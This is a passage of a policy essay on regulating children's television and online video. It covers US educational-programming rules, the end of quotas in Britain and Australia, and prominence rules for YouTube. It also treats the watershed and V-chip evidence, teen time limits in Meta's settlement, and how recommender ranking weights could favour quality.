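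The FCC (2005) later required a single symbol, E/I, on screen throughout every core program. In ten focus groups that GAO held in 2010 and 2011, 44 of 90 parents recognized the symbol and only two knew what it meant. The groups were not a representative sample, but a representative one would be unlikely to show that most parents understood the symbol.

The public rarely complained about program content, and complaints from advocacy groups could take years to resolve. In 2004, one group asked the FCC to deny a Washington station's renewal over a program in which an expert found "no palpable message". The case was still pending in 2011. The FCC did occasionally act, most notably by fining Univision, but a station that aired three hours of dull programs a week ran little risk of a penalty.

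### The 2019 relaxation

The FCC loosened the rule in 2019 because children were watching much less broadcast television and could find educational programs in many other places. Stations can now meet an annual total of 156 hours instead of three hours every week, and can air the programs as early as 6 a.m. Up to 52 of those hours may be specials or short segments, and another 52 may air on a secondary channel. A station that uses both options in full needs only one hour a week of regular educational programs on its main channel.

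The argument for the earlier start was weaker than it looked. In 1996 the FCC ruled out 6 a.m. because fewer than 5 percent of children were watching then on a weekday. In 2019 it cited data showing that 20.7 percent of children used a television between 6 and 7 a.m. during an average week. This figure includes any child who watched at least once during the week, so it doesn't show that the audience at 6 a.m. on a given day had grown.

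The evidence on viewing was much more persuasive. An educational program on NBC or CBS stations averaged 57,000 viewers aged 2 to 17 across hundreds of stations, and fewer than 90 of those viewers per station watched through an antenna. Meanwhile, supply had grown sharply because each secondary digital channel had to carry its own educational programs. In New York, core educational programming rose from 56 hours a week in 1998 to 323 in 2010, according to the GAO.

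The FCC abolished that extra duty for secondary channels, partly because children had alternatives such as Qubo, a free channel that aired 111 hours of educational programs a week. Qubo's owner promised to remain dedicated to children whatever the FCC decided, but a new owner closed the channel in 2021.

### Britain and Australia without quotas

Britain and Australia removed quotas from commercial broadcasters that had been making a lot of children's television. Until 2003 Britain required its main commercial channels to show set amounts. The Communications Act of that year let them decide for themselves, as long as they consulted Ofcom before making significant changes. Their spending on new British children's programs fell from £59 million in 2003 to about £3 million in 2013. The BBC continued to commission programs and soon accounted for nearly all the money that Britain's public service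 broadcasters spent on them. (That group includes commercial channels such as ITV and Channel 4, which have public duties in their licenses.)

The decline had other causes besides the relaxed quota. Satellite channels were taking the audience, the food advertising restrictions began in 2007, and a recession followed. Those pressures explain why broadcasters wanted to leave children's television, and the change in the law let them. In 2017 Parliament gave Ofcom the power to restore requirements, but Ofcom asked broadcasters for voluntary plans instead.

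Australia had a stricter system. Each commercial network had to show 260 hours a year of programs for school-age children and 130 hours for preschoolers, and some of it had to be new Australian drama. The government suspended the quotas during the pandemic in 2020 and abolished them from January 2021. Networks still had to show Australian programs, but they could meet the new requirement entirely with drama and documentaries for adults. New Australian children's programs on these networks fell from about 605 hours in 2019 to 95 in 2022.

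The pandemic disrupted production for some of that period, but the drop is too large and has lasted too long for the pandemic to be the main cause. The Australian change is therefore fairly good evidence that the quotas had been keeping programs on the air. Children may not have lost much, however, as the networks had argued, with some justification, that few children were still watching.

### Paying for programs instead

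A government that wants children's programs can also pay for them. A public broadcaster can air a preschool program even when a program for adults would make more money. PBS requires its member stations to offer at least seven hours of children's educational programs each weekday. Its 24-hour children's channel, which started in 2017, reaches 95 percent of American homes with a television. According to figures that public television gave the FCC, children in low-income families spent 47 percent more time watching PBS after the channel began. The Australian and British public broadcasters remained the main source of new children's programs after the quotas ended.

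Public funding carries a political risk because legislators can withdraw it. In July 2025 Congress canceled $1.1 billion in funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had supported PBS and its stations, and the corporation shut down. A quota on commercial stations costs the government almost nothing and is harder to remove in a budget dispute.

Production funds are a smaller intervention. Britain's Young Audiences Content Fund had up to £57 million for a three-year trial beginning in 2019. It paid up to half the cost of a program if a free channel had agreed to show it. The fund supported more than 50 productions, but the government ended it in 2022. Australia gave its children's television foundation an extra A$20 million over two years when it abolished the quotas.

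Tax credits are more durable but reach fewer people. According to a summary of evidence to the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee in December 2025, the credits work only when a producer already has most of the money, and are irrelevant to independent creators such as Maddie Moate, who makes educational videos for YouTube. Broadcasters told the committee in April 2026 that they now depend on foreign partners to finance children's programs.

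### Stocking good videos and showing them

All of these policies increase the supply of good programs. Platforms already have more good children's videos than any child could watch, so exposure, meaning what children see, matters more there than supply. The same committee heard in January 2026 that only 19 percent of the YouTube videos watched by children aged 3 and under were suitable for their age.

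Suppose a platform's children's catalog has a million videos, and independent reviewers consider 300,000 of them, or 30 percent, beneficial. These videos account for 2 percent of children's viewing time, so a child who watches for 90 minutes a day sees less than two minutes of them on average. The company would easily satisfy a duty to stock good videos, and it could truthfully advertise its 300,000 educational videos.

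Adding more beneficial videos would not help much. In this example, the average beneficial video gets about a twentieth of the viewing time that other videos get. If the platform added 750,000 similar videos, beneficial ones would make up 60 percent of the catalog. But if the viewing ratio stayed the same, their share of watch time would rise only from 2 percent to about 7 percent, or six minutes a day.

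Suppose the platform adds no new videos but gives beneficial ones one in five of the places in a child's feed. If children watch each of these for half as long as they watch other videos, beneficial videos will account for 11 percent of viewing time, or ten minutes a day. This adds no production costs, and children can still skip any video they don't want to watch.

A duty to show good videos could set a target for how often the platform offers them or for how long children watch them. A target for offers is safer because the platform controls what it offers, whereas a watch-time target would give it a reason to hide everything else or make educational videos as hard to stop watching as the rest. But a platform could meet a target for offers by putting the videos at the bottom of the screen or recommending them at six in the morning. Television needed its 7 a.m. rule for the same reason.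 A useful target would therefore count only offers in prominent positions at times when children are using the service.

### Britain's plan for prominence

Britain already regulates prominence on television. Program guides must list the public service channels near the top, and the Media Act 2024 extends this to the broadcasters' apps on smart televisions. The law doesn't cover the order of videos on YouTube, which British children now use more than any other app or site, according to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Children's TV and video content*.

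In 2025 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, wrote to YouTube, other video platforms and Ofcom asking that high-quality children's programs be easier to find, The London Weekly reported. YouTube replied that it already offered "safe, age-appropriate online experiences". That July, Ofcom recommended that YouTube give public service programs prominence on fair commercial terms, and said the government should legislate if necessary.

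The UK government published a consultation paper on June 23, 2026. Its main proposal concerns news, but Televisual reported that it also considers making all public service content "prominent, discoverable and promoted" wherever people watch. This would include children's programs. Press Gazette reported that the government plans to ask platforms to act voluntarily first and could legislate if they refuse. *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* (Sood, 2026) reports that YouTube warned creators it might have to recommend certain news channels over their videos. The consultation closed on August 31.

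YouTube had already set out its wider objections to members of Parliament. In the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Alex Rawle, YouTube's UK head of public policy, described the company as a distribution platform that commissions nothing and needs its own kind of regulation. He argued that a broadcaster pushes programs at viewers, while YouTube's users pull in videos through their viewing history and other behavior. Natasha Irons, a committee member and former Channel 4 employee, thought this amounted to a personalized television schedule.

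Irons has the stronger argument when it comes to young children. A child who watches whatever plays next has not asked for it, as she would have by searching for crocodiles, and Hiniker's playlist study suggests that she might have stopped if the app had let her.

YouTube's practical objection is stronger. It told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the BBC's limited visibility was a "supply problem", because the BBC had too few children's programs to fill the space YouTube had offered. Broadcasters told the committee in April that YouTube brings in too little money and recommends their programs too seldom for new children's programs to recover their costs there. Both accounts could be true, because a broadcaster will not upload more until it expects an audience, which leaves the platform with little to promote. Videos labeled made for kids also earn less per view because they cannot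 carry personalized advertising, which makes the problem worse. A prominence rule would therefore probably work better alongside a production fund or a minimum payment to producers.

The British proposal would also promote the wrong content in some cases. It favors public service broadcasters, which is simple to enforce because everyone knows who they are. But some of their children's programs are pure entertainment, and some of the best science videos come from individuals, so the rule would promote a forgettable ITV cartoon over one of Moate's videos.

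### Who should certify quality

A rule based on quality needs someone to judge quality, and American television shows the risk of leaving that judgment to the company that benefits. Schmitt found that some stations reported *DuckTales* and *Hercules* as educational even though the suppliers had said the shows were not designed to educate. Parents in all ten of GAO's focus groups wanted the television industry to have little or no part in the decision. YouTube has its own quality principles for children's videos, which it described to Parliament in *Letter from Alex Rawle, Head of Public Policy, YouTube UK* (Rawle, 2026). These principles may be sensible, but YouTube applies them itself and earns more when children watch longer.

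A government agency can judge which programs meet the requirement. For decades the Australian regulator assessed children's programs before they could count toward the quota. But officials with this power could also reject a program for its politics, and an American court would be unlikely to allow such a system.

Independent reviewers are the best of the three options. The makers of *Sesame Street* proposed a version of this to the FCC in the 1990s, in which educational programs would have independent advisers, written goals and an evaluation of whether they worked. The FCC adopted only the written goals because it did not want to intrude on how stations made programs. Reviewers can be reasonably consistent. When two of Annenberg's reviewers scored the same episode, they agreed on 89 percent of their judgments. But reviewers still have to decide what counts as beneficial, and people disagree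 about that. Some parents in GAO's groups considered reality programs about teenage pregnancy educational, and others did not want television to teach life lessons at all. A platform could recognize several reviewing organizations and let parents choose among them.

A prominence rule requires only enough approved videos to fill the reserved places, so it can work even though people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day, which is too much for anyone to review. A child who watched 90 minutes a day would take 18 years to finish a library of 10,000 hours, and 20 reviewers who each watched 25 hours a week could check it in 20 weeks. New videos from an approved maker could be added immediately, with reviewers checking a random sample afterwards.

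The reviewers should accept applications from anyone and charge small creators little or nothing. Otherwise, the library will contain mostly the work of large broadcasters. The platform's other rules also have to be compatible with the library. YouTube Kids removes sponsored videos, which protects children from advertising but also excludes some good educational videos whose makers have no other way to pay for them. A fund that replaced the sponsors' money would let those videos back in without the advertising.

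## Using time limits, ratings and parental controls

Quotas and prominence rules put good programs in front of children but don't keep unsuitable ones away from them, most of which are legal because adults want to watch them. Regulators have held such programs back until late in the evening, or left parents to block them using ratings. Both approaches need cooperation at home, since children have to go to bed and parents have to learn the ratings and use the controls.

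### Adult programs after nine

British television channels may not generally show material unsuitable for children between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m. The 9 p.m. boundary, known as the watershed, dates from the 1960s, and Ofcom now enforces it. Parents need no equipment and only have to remember a single time of day. Ofcom's surveys have found that about nine in ten adults know about the watershed, whereas hardly any parents in GAO's focus groups understood the American E/I symbol.

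The watershed does not protect a child who is still watching at 10pm, or who plays last night's crime drama at breakfast. Broadcasters' apps therefore rely on warnings and PINs, so parents again have to supervise what their children watch.

The United States tried something similar in 1975. After public criticism of sex and violence on television, the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, pressed the three national networks to keep the first hour of prime time, from 8 to 9 p.m., suitable for families. CBS's president would agree only if ABC and NBC did too, because he feared losing viewers to them. All three adopted the Family Viewing Hour that fall, and the broadcasters' association extended it to local stations' programs from 7 p.m. CBS moved *All in the Family*, the most popular show in the country, to 9 p.m.

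The show's producer, Norman Lear, and the Hollywood guilds sued. In November 1976 a federal judge, Warren Ferguson, ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment. He thought the idea had merit, but found that the FCC had lobbied the networks in private when it should have held public hearings, and that the broadcasters' association had acted under duress. An appeals court set his ruling aside in 1979 because it thought the FCC should have considered the complaint first. By then the networks had dropped the policy, but they kept showing family comedies early in the evening by choice.

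### Night limits on a feed

A watershed for a feed can limit when children use it instead of when particular programs air. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to about $18 billion to settle claims by most American states that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to make children use them compulsively. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta will block users under 18 from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block. It will also silence notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. Direct messages are exempt from the night block, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), so teenagers can still stay up messaging friends.

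Many teenagers are on their phones at those hours. The pediatrician Jason Nagata, whose analysis appears in Michigan Public's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026), found that social media was the type of app they used most between midnight and 4 a.m. But a block on one company's apps removes little of that use. Lauren Hale, a sleep researcher at Stony Brook University, and her co-authors applied the settlement's rules retrospectively to app records from a large American study of adolescents. Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, reports the results:

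| Rule | Meta's apps only | All five major platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who would ever reach a two-hour daily cap | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented on days over the cap | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Use prevented on nights when the midnight block applied | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Late-night notifications silenced | 9 | 25 |

Hale calls these figures an "outer limit". They take no account of teenagers who switch to another app or parents who lift the restrictions.

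The settlement tries to deal with switching by tying some of its terms to cooperation from Meta's rivals. Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The night block will also expand to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms accept similar terms. CBS had the same worry in 1975, but it had only two competitors to persuade, and all three networks answered to the same regulator.

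A longer block would probably help sleep more, since much late use happens before midnight. In another paper that Spangler describes, Hale and her colleagues found that on nights when young people used their phones more than usual, they fell asleep over an hour later and lost more than 20 minutes of sleep. Differences between families cannot explain this result, because the study compared each person's nights with their own usual pattern. But trouble sleeping may also lead young people to use their phones more.

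Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes a month-long pilot of social media restrictions that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned with 309 families of teenagers aged 13 to 17. Some teenagers had 15 minutes a day per app, some had a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and some removed the apps altogether. According to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, families found the curfew easiest to keep, and it brought the most consistent reports of better sleep. Teenagers complied least with the 15-minute limit, which cut them off in the middle of conversations. Removing the apps helped concentration and family time most but caused the worst social difficulties. The researchers relied on interviews with families who knew which restriction they had, so the pilot is better evidence of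 which restrictions families can keep than of how much the teenagers slept.

The government then chose a much shorter curfew than the one it had piloted. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) sets out a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. for users aged 16 and 17, who will be able to switch it off. Britain plans to bar younger children from social media from spring 2027. The pilot's results don't show whether a block that starts three hours later, and that teenagers can switch off, improves sleep.

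### Ratings from the people who make the programs

Parents who want to restrict particular programs, rather than hours of viewing, need to know what each program contains. In 1996 Congress required a rating system and the V-chip, a device in the television that reads each program's rating and blocks programs with ratings the parent has ruled out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2007), the FCC adopted an industry-devised system in March 1998, and every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more had to contain the chip by January 2000. The ratings run from TV-Y, for all children, to TV-MA, for adults. Additional letters indicate particular content, such as V for violence, D for suggestive dialogue and FV for fantasy violence in children's shows.

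Networks and producers rate their own programs, and they have a reason to be lenient because a stricter rating can put off advertisers and cause some TV sets to block the show. Viewers can complain to an industry-run board, but in 2019 the FCC told Congress that the board was not accessible or transparent enough.

In 1998, the researcher Dale Kunkel found that about four in five programs containing violence did not carry the V label. Some were exempt because their violence was mild. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found four or more violent incidents in over a quarter of children's shows, but not all networks used the fantasy-violence label on these shows, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. In a 2001 Kaiser Family Foundation survey, 92 percent of parents thought the ratings useful, but two in five called them inaccurate (Los Angeles Times, 2001).

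Standards have probably loosened too. The Parents Television Council, a campaign group, counted about 28 percent more violence in programs rated TV-PG in 2017–18 than a decade earlier. The evidence from films is stronger, although a separate industry board rates them. Academic researchers found that gun violence in the most popular PG-13 films more than tripled between 1985 and 2012. Parents' own standards may have changed as well, but a parent who set a V-chip to block TV-14 and never changed the setting would have let in more violence each year without knowing it.

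App stores have copied the weakest part of this system by basing an app's age rating largely on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. The rating also covers the whole app, so Instagram's rating is the same whether a child's feed is full of puppies or extreme diets.

Services also filter individual posts and videos. YouTube's optional Restricted Mode uses software to hide videos that may be unsuitable, and in 2017 the company admitted that it had wrongly hidden many by gay and transgender creators. Meta places teenagers in a "13+" setting modeled on film ratings. Ortutay (2026), in *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, objects that the settlement lets Meta define harm. By contrast, David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement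 Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) that state attorneys general could enforce restrictions that already cover information about sexual health and abortion. Both objections are reasonable, and together they support publishing the criteria and having an outside reviewer check for wrongly hidden videos as well as missed ones.

### Why parents left the V-chip off

Before the V-chip arrived, 65 percent of parents said they would use one, according to the National Catholic Register's *Poll Says Most Parents Look To TV Ratings for Guidance*. But only 7 percent of parents used one in a later Kaiser survey, CBS News' *V-Chip Still Not Taking Flight* reported. In that survey, 40 percent of families had a set with a V-chip, and 17 percent of those used it. Over half of the owners did not know they had one. More parents, 56 percent, used the ratings.

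In *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use*, Jordan and Woodard (2003) tested whether parents would use the V-chip if someone explained it, which surveys cannot show. They randomly assigned 150 Philadelphia families with children aged 7 to 10 to three groups. Researchers delivered a television with a V-chip to 58 families, taught the mothers to program it and explained the ratings. Another 52 families got the same television and a quick tour of its features, including the parental controls menu. The remaining 40 got money instead. The researchers concealed the study's purpose, and only 11 percent of parents guessed it.

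A year later, 9 of the 110 families with a new television had the V-chip switched on. Another 24 had tried it, but 14 of them turned it off after getting it working and 10 never got it working. The other 77, or 70 percent, had never used it. Training helped a little. The device was tried by 36 percent of the trained families and 23 percent of the others, but only about 10 percent of the trained families were using it at the end.

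The V-chip was hard to use. A parent had to get through at least five menus, which disappeared if she was slow, and then lock the settings with a password. Several families missed this last step and thought they were blocking programs when they weren't. More than a third said their television could not block programs by rating, although the researchers had told them it could. Only 5 of the 110 mothers knew what the D label meant. Some families had other reasons for not using it. Among families who never tried the V-chip, 32 percent said they did not need it and another 23 percent trusted their children's choices.

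Jordan and Woodard then programmed the V-chip themselves for 28 families, following the parents' wishes, and asked them to leave it on for a month. The mothers gave it a median score of 8 out of 10, and 16 of them said they were very likely to keep using it. These families had volunteered, so they were probably keener on the V-chip than most parents, but the result still suggests many parents like a control once someone else has set it up.

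The V-chip did little to change what their children watched, though. Most parents blocked only programs rated TV-14 or TV-MA, which were seldom the children's favorites. The V-chip did not block commercials or news, which some mothers worried about more. The average family also had four televisions, so a determined child could watch in another room.

### Limits that a child can dismiss

Optional tools have fared about as badly on social media. Fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on by the end of 2022, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. Teenagers rarely use tools to restrict themselves either. Internal documents from the 2026 trial, described by eNCA (2026), show adoption rates of 1.8 percent for Instagram's Take a Break reminders and 8.7 percent for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night.

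Turning a feature on by default avoids the problem of low adoption, but does not guarantee that it will change behaviour. In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. A teenager who reaches it can enter a passcode and keep watching, while a child under 13 needs a parent to allow another 30 minutes (Fortune, 2023). In TikTok's own test, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use by about 1.4 percent, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents described in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

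Kentucky's lawsuit alleges that TikTok did not want its time-limit tool to reduce teenagers' use by much. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the state says the company measured the tool's success partly by "improving public trust" through media coverage, and planned to reconsider the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10 percent. This is one side's account, but it fits Jordan and Natarajan's view that companies comply in visible ways without changing their business.

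Instagram turned on Take a Break reminders by default for teenagers in late 2024, but users could still swipe them away. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that such reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped" (Michigan Public, 2026).

Limits can work when they are harder to override. In a 2022 paper, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom could set daily limits on their own apps. Many had to wait several minutes before they could override a limit, and some could not override it at all that day. Participants with the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, browsers and YouTube, a fall of 16 percent. The result doesn't carry over directly to teenagers whose limits are imposed on them, because adults who choose their own limits may respond better.

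| Control | Starting position | Who can lift it | Use or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip | Off | Parent | On in 8% of homes after a year |
| Instagram's Take a Break, at first | Off | Teenager | 1.8% adoption |
| TikTok's 60-minute limit | On | Teenager, with a passcode | 1.5 minutes less a day |
| Britain's night block, ages 16–17 | On | Teenager | Not yet in force |
| Meta's two-hour limit | On | Parent | Not yet measured |

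Meta's limit is the strictest of these because a teenager cannot lift it alone. California law sets a default of one hour for personalized feeds, which a parent can also change. Meta will add up a teenager's time on Facebook and Instagram, including on any second account it detects. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reports that messaging and long-form video do not count. Meta could therefore keep a teenager on the app beyond two hours by recommending longer videos. The agreement also interrupts scrolling after 15 minutes, and again at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use. The Oregon Department of Justice calls these interruptions "mandatory pauses" and Meta calls them prompts. If a teenager can swipe them away, they will probably achieve no more than Take a Break did.

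The settlement leaves autoplay and the personalized feed on unless a teenager or parent turns them off. Britain plans to turn both off by default for users aged 16 and 17, who can turn them back on. If both plans go ahead, researchers could get a rough but useful measure of how much defaults matter by comparing how many teenagers of the same age use each feature in the two countries.

### How much to leave to parents

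Low use of a parental control does not prove that the control failed. A mother who watches television with her daughter has little need for a V-chip, and more than half of the Philadelphia families who never tried one gave similar reasons. Families also disagree about what is suitable, and parents know things about their child that a platform does not, such as whether the child uses Instagram to talk to a father who works abroad.

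Older children have a claim to decide for themselves, which DSIT gives as a reason to let 16- and 17-year-olds change their settings. Greene objects that under Meta's settlement only parents can relax the restrictions, and that doing so gives them a lot of information about their teenager's contacts and online activity. For a gay teenager with hostile parents, this disclosure could do more harm than another hour of scrolling.

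Relying on parents is difficult because they have very unequal amounts of time and skill. When Jordan and Woodard asked mothers to block violent TV-MA programs on a single television, only 27 percent felt able to do it. A parent today may have to find the settings on a phone, a tablet, a games console and half a dozen apps. A parent who works nights can't take the phone away at midnight. The British government told Parliament that making services safe by default is the responsibility of "industry, not parents", according to Parallel Parliament's *"Growing up in the Online World" Consultation* (2026).

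Parental controls may not help much even when parents use them. Meta's Project MYST, a survey conducted with the University of Chicago, found that parental supervision made very little difference to compulsive use, according to Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction*. Parents may supervise more closely because a child already has a problem, which would hide any benefit. The survey also found that teenagers who had experienced stressful events had more trouble moderating their use, and their parents may well have been under strain too. Some controls also do not work as advertised. A June 2026 report found that more than half of platforms' child safety features were not working (Duffy, 2026, *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*).

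For younger children, the best compromise is a protective default that a parent can lift. Children are then protected even if their parents have no time to adjust the settings, and parents who want different rules need to change only one setting. With the V-chip, by contrast, parents who wanted protection had to work through menus to turn it on. The choice is harder for 16- and 17-year-olds, because a limit they can lift themselves respects their independence, but TikTok's test suggests that it may hardly change what they do. A waiting period might help. For example, if a request to turn off the night block took effect the next day, teenagers couldn't lift it at one in the morning to finish a video.

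Any such default will need checking against how families use it. If 80 percent of parents lift a two-hour limit, the limit may be too strict, or children may have pressured their parents into lifting it. Regulators would need such figures before they could investigate which explanation is right, and companies have been slow to provide them. At the 2026 trial, Mosseri could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed how many teen accounts had parental controls turned on.

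## Changing what a recommender system optimizes

Time limits and night blocks restrict when children can use a feed, but they don't change how it ranks content. A teenager under Meta's two-hour daily limit still sees whatever the ranking objective favors. Changing that objective would also help children whose parents never change the settings.

Most large platforms calculate the score of an item *i* for a user *u* by adding up weighted predictions:

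score(*u*, *i*) = w₁ × f₁(*u*, *i*) + w₂ × f₂(*u*, *i*) + …

Each f is a prediction, such as how many minutes this child will watch a video or how likely she is to share it. Each w is a weight the company chooses. Suppose each predicted minute of viewing adds 1 point, and a share adds 10 points multiplied by its probability. A video with 3 predicted minutes and a 20 percent chance of a share scores 5, so it beats one that she would watch for 4 minutes and never share. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

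### How companies set the weights

Companies test new weights on a random group of users, typically for one or two weeks before launch. Some also keep a group of users on the old version for 6 to 12 months to measure the long-term effect.

Platforms mostly want to know whether a change improves retention, or how many people keep coming back. Retention is a better guide than clicks. In 2012 YouTube began optimizing for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. People at the workshop also found that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, predict retention better than a quick like.

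Finding the best weights is still difficult. Testing each combination takes a large, long experiment, so companies can try only a few. They have far more data on past behavior, but people who comment a lot differ from other users in many ways, and those differences distort estimates based on that data.

Retention is also weaker evidence of benefit for a child than for an adult. An adult who regrets her evenings on an app may stop opening it, whereas a four-year-old comes back because her father hands her the tablet while he cooks.

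### When longer sessions leave a viewer worse off

A platform that maximizes engagement could fail to make its users happy, even if that were its only goal. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model. Each viewer has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. The model treats the reflective side's preferences as what the person really wants. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the viewer automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to continue.

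The result depends on four numbers:

- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side. The researchers call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side is interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.

On average, the reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. Impulse then adds another p/(1 − p) items, and each of those costs the viewer W. So:

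expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1, and let the platform choose steadily more moreish videos:

| p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions double from 5 items to 10 while the viewer's benefit falls to zero. In the last row, a visit would leave the viewer worse off, so she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the viewer with no net benefit.

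Suppose the platform instead finds more satisfying videos, so that p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.9. The viewer again watches 10 items, but her net benefit is 10. The platform records the same session length in both cases.

In another version of the model, moreish videos are also more valuable, as a chemistry lesson with explosions might be. In that version, the viewer's benefit rises with engagement up to a point and then falls. A rule against anything that grabs a child's attention would therefore exclude some good videos.

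The model assumes that viewers can predict how a visit will turn out and will avoid an app that makes them worse off. A six-year-old can't do that. In the last row, she would open the app anyway, watch 14 items on average, and end up with a net loss of 4. Her parents could stop her from using it, but only if they noticed the problem.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of this gap between behavior and preference among adults. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed (the chronological feed), then asked which ones the person wanted to see. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard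 deviations, but liked its political choices less than the political tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices also expressed much more anger.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what people said they wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore narrow what people see, though the simulation did not change anyone's real feed. The gap was concentrated in one kind of content, and a similar audit of children's feeds would have to find out which kind matters for them. Pranks and toy videos are obvious candidates.

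### Ten possible changes

A company can change the score itself, restrict what the score may choose from, or give the viewer more control.

| Change | Data needed | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality term in the score | Expert ratings for each age group and language | Some viewing time, at least at first | Makers raise the measured quality without improving the video |
| Surveys of children and parents | Many short answers | Interruptions | Answers depend on the wording and on who replies |
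| Delayed outcomes | Sleep, mood or learning, measured weeks later | Large, slow studies | Nobody can tell which videos caused the result |
| Hard exclusions | Reviewers or an accurate classifier | Good videos wrongly removed | The ranking favors whatever is barely allowed |
| Caps on a theme | Theme labels and recent viewing history | Less of a harmless interest | Similar videos get different labels |
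| Minimum share for reviewed videos | A reviewed library | Reviewers' pay and some viewing time | The most moreish approved videos fill the places |
| Non-personalized feed | None about the viewer | Less relevant videos | Popular channels or frequent uploaders dominate |
| Reviewed catalog only | A review of every item | Much less choice | Children leave for an open platform |
| Requests in ordinary language | The request and a language model | Computing and the user's effort | Few people use it |
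| Natural stopping points | None | Viewing time | The child opens another app |

### Adding quality to the score

Suppose a platform predicts that a child will watch video A for 8 minutes and video B for 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rates A's quality at 0.2 and B's at 0.8. The new score is:

score = minutes + λ × quality

The weight λ is the number of minutes of viewing that the company will give up for one full point of quality. B ranks above A when 5 + 0.8λ is greater than 8 + 0.2λ, which happens when λ exceeds 5. At λ = 6, B scores 9.8 and A scores 9.2.

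The maker of video A now adds a counting song, puts "learn colors" in the title and writes tidy captions. The platform's software raises the video's quality rating from 0.2 to 0.7, although children learn no more from it than before. A's score rises to 12.2 and it wins again. Any rating above 0.3 would have been enough to win.

The platform could increase λ, but with ratings of 0.7 and 0.8, B ranks first only if λ exceeds 30. At that weight, a rating error of 0.1 counts as much as three minutes of viewing, so the software's mistakes would decide many rankings. A better response is to have people watch a random sample of highly rated videos and lower a maker's ratings if its videos were rated too highly. American stations exploited a similar weakness when they reported ordinary cartoons as educational.

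Two experiments on real feeds suggest that quality terms reduce user activity at first but increase it later. Facebook showed a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, which mostly meant weaker penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, these users were more active, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

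An ordinary two-week test would probably have led both companies to the wrong conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the experiments, give no separate results for minors. Quality in these experiments meant little more than the absence of junk. A children's platform would need ratings of whether a video suits a particular age, and age-appropriate videos might not improve retention in the same way.

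### YouTube's quality principles

In July 2019 YouTube changed its ranking to favor what it called "quality family content". Some preschool channels gained viewers and others collapsed. Taipei Times (2019) reported that one creator had posted a chart showing a 98 percent drop in three days. PBS Kids was reportedly among the channels that gained (Engadget, 2019). YouTube did not explain how it defined quality. Keeping the criteria secret makes a rating harder to manipulate, but it means honest creators don't know what to improve.

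YouTube published a set of principles in 2021. The current version, YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content*, favors videos that encourage kindness and healthy habits, curiosity, imaginative play and life skills, or that show children a wide range of people and places. It describes six kinds of low-quality video:

- heavily promotional videos, including unboxing videos
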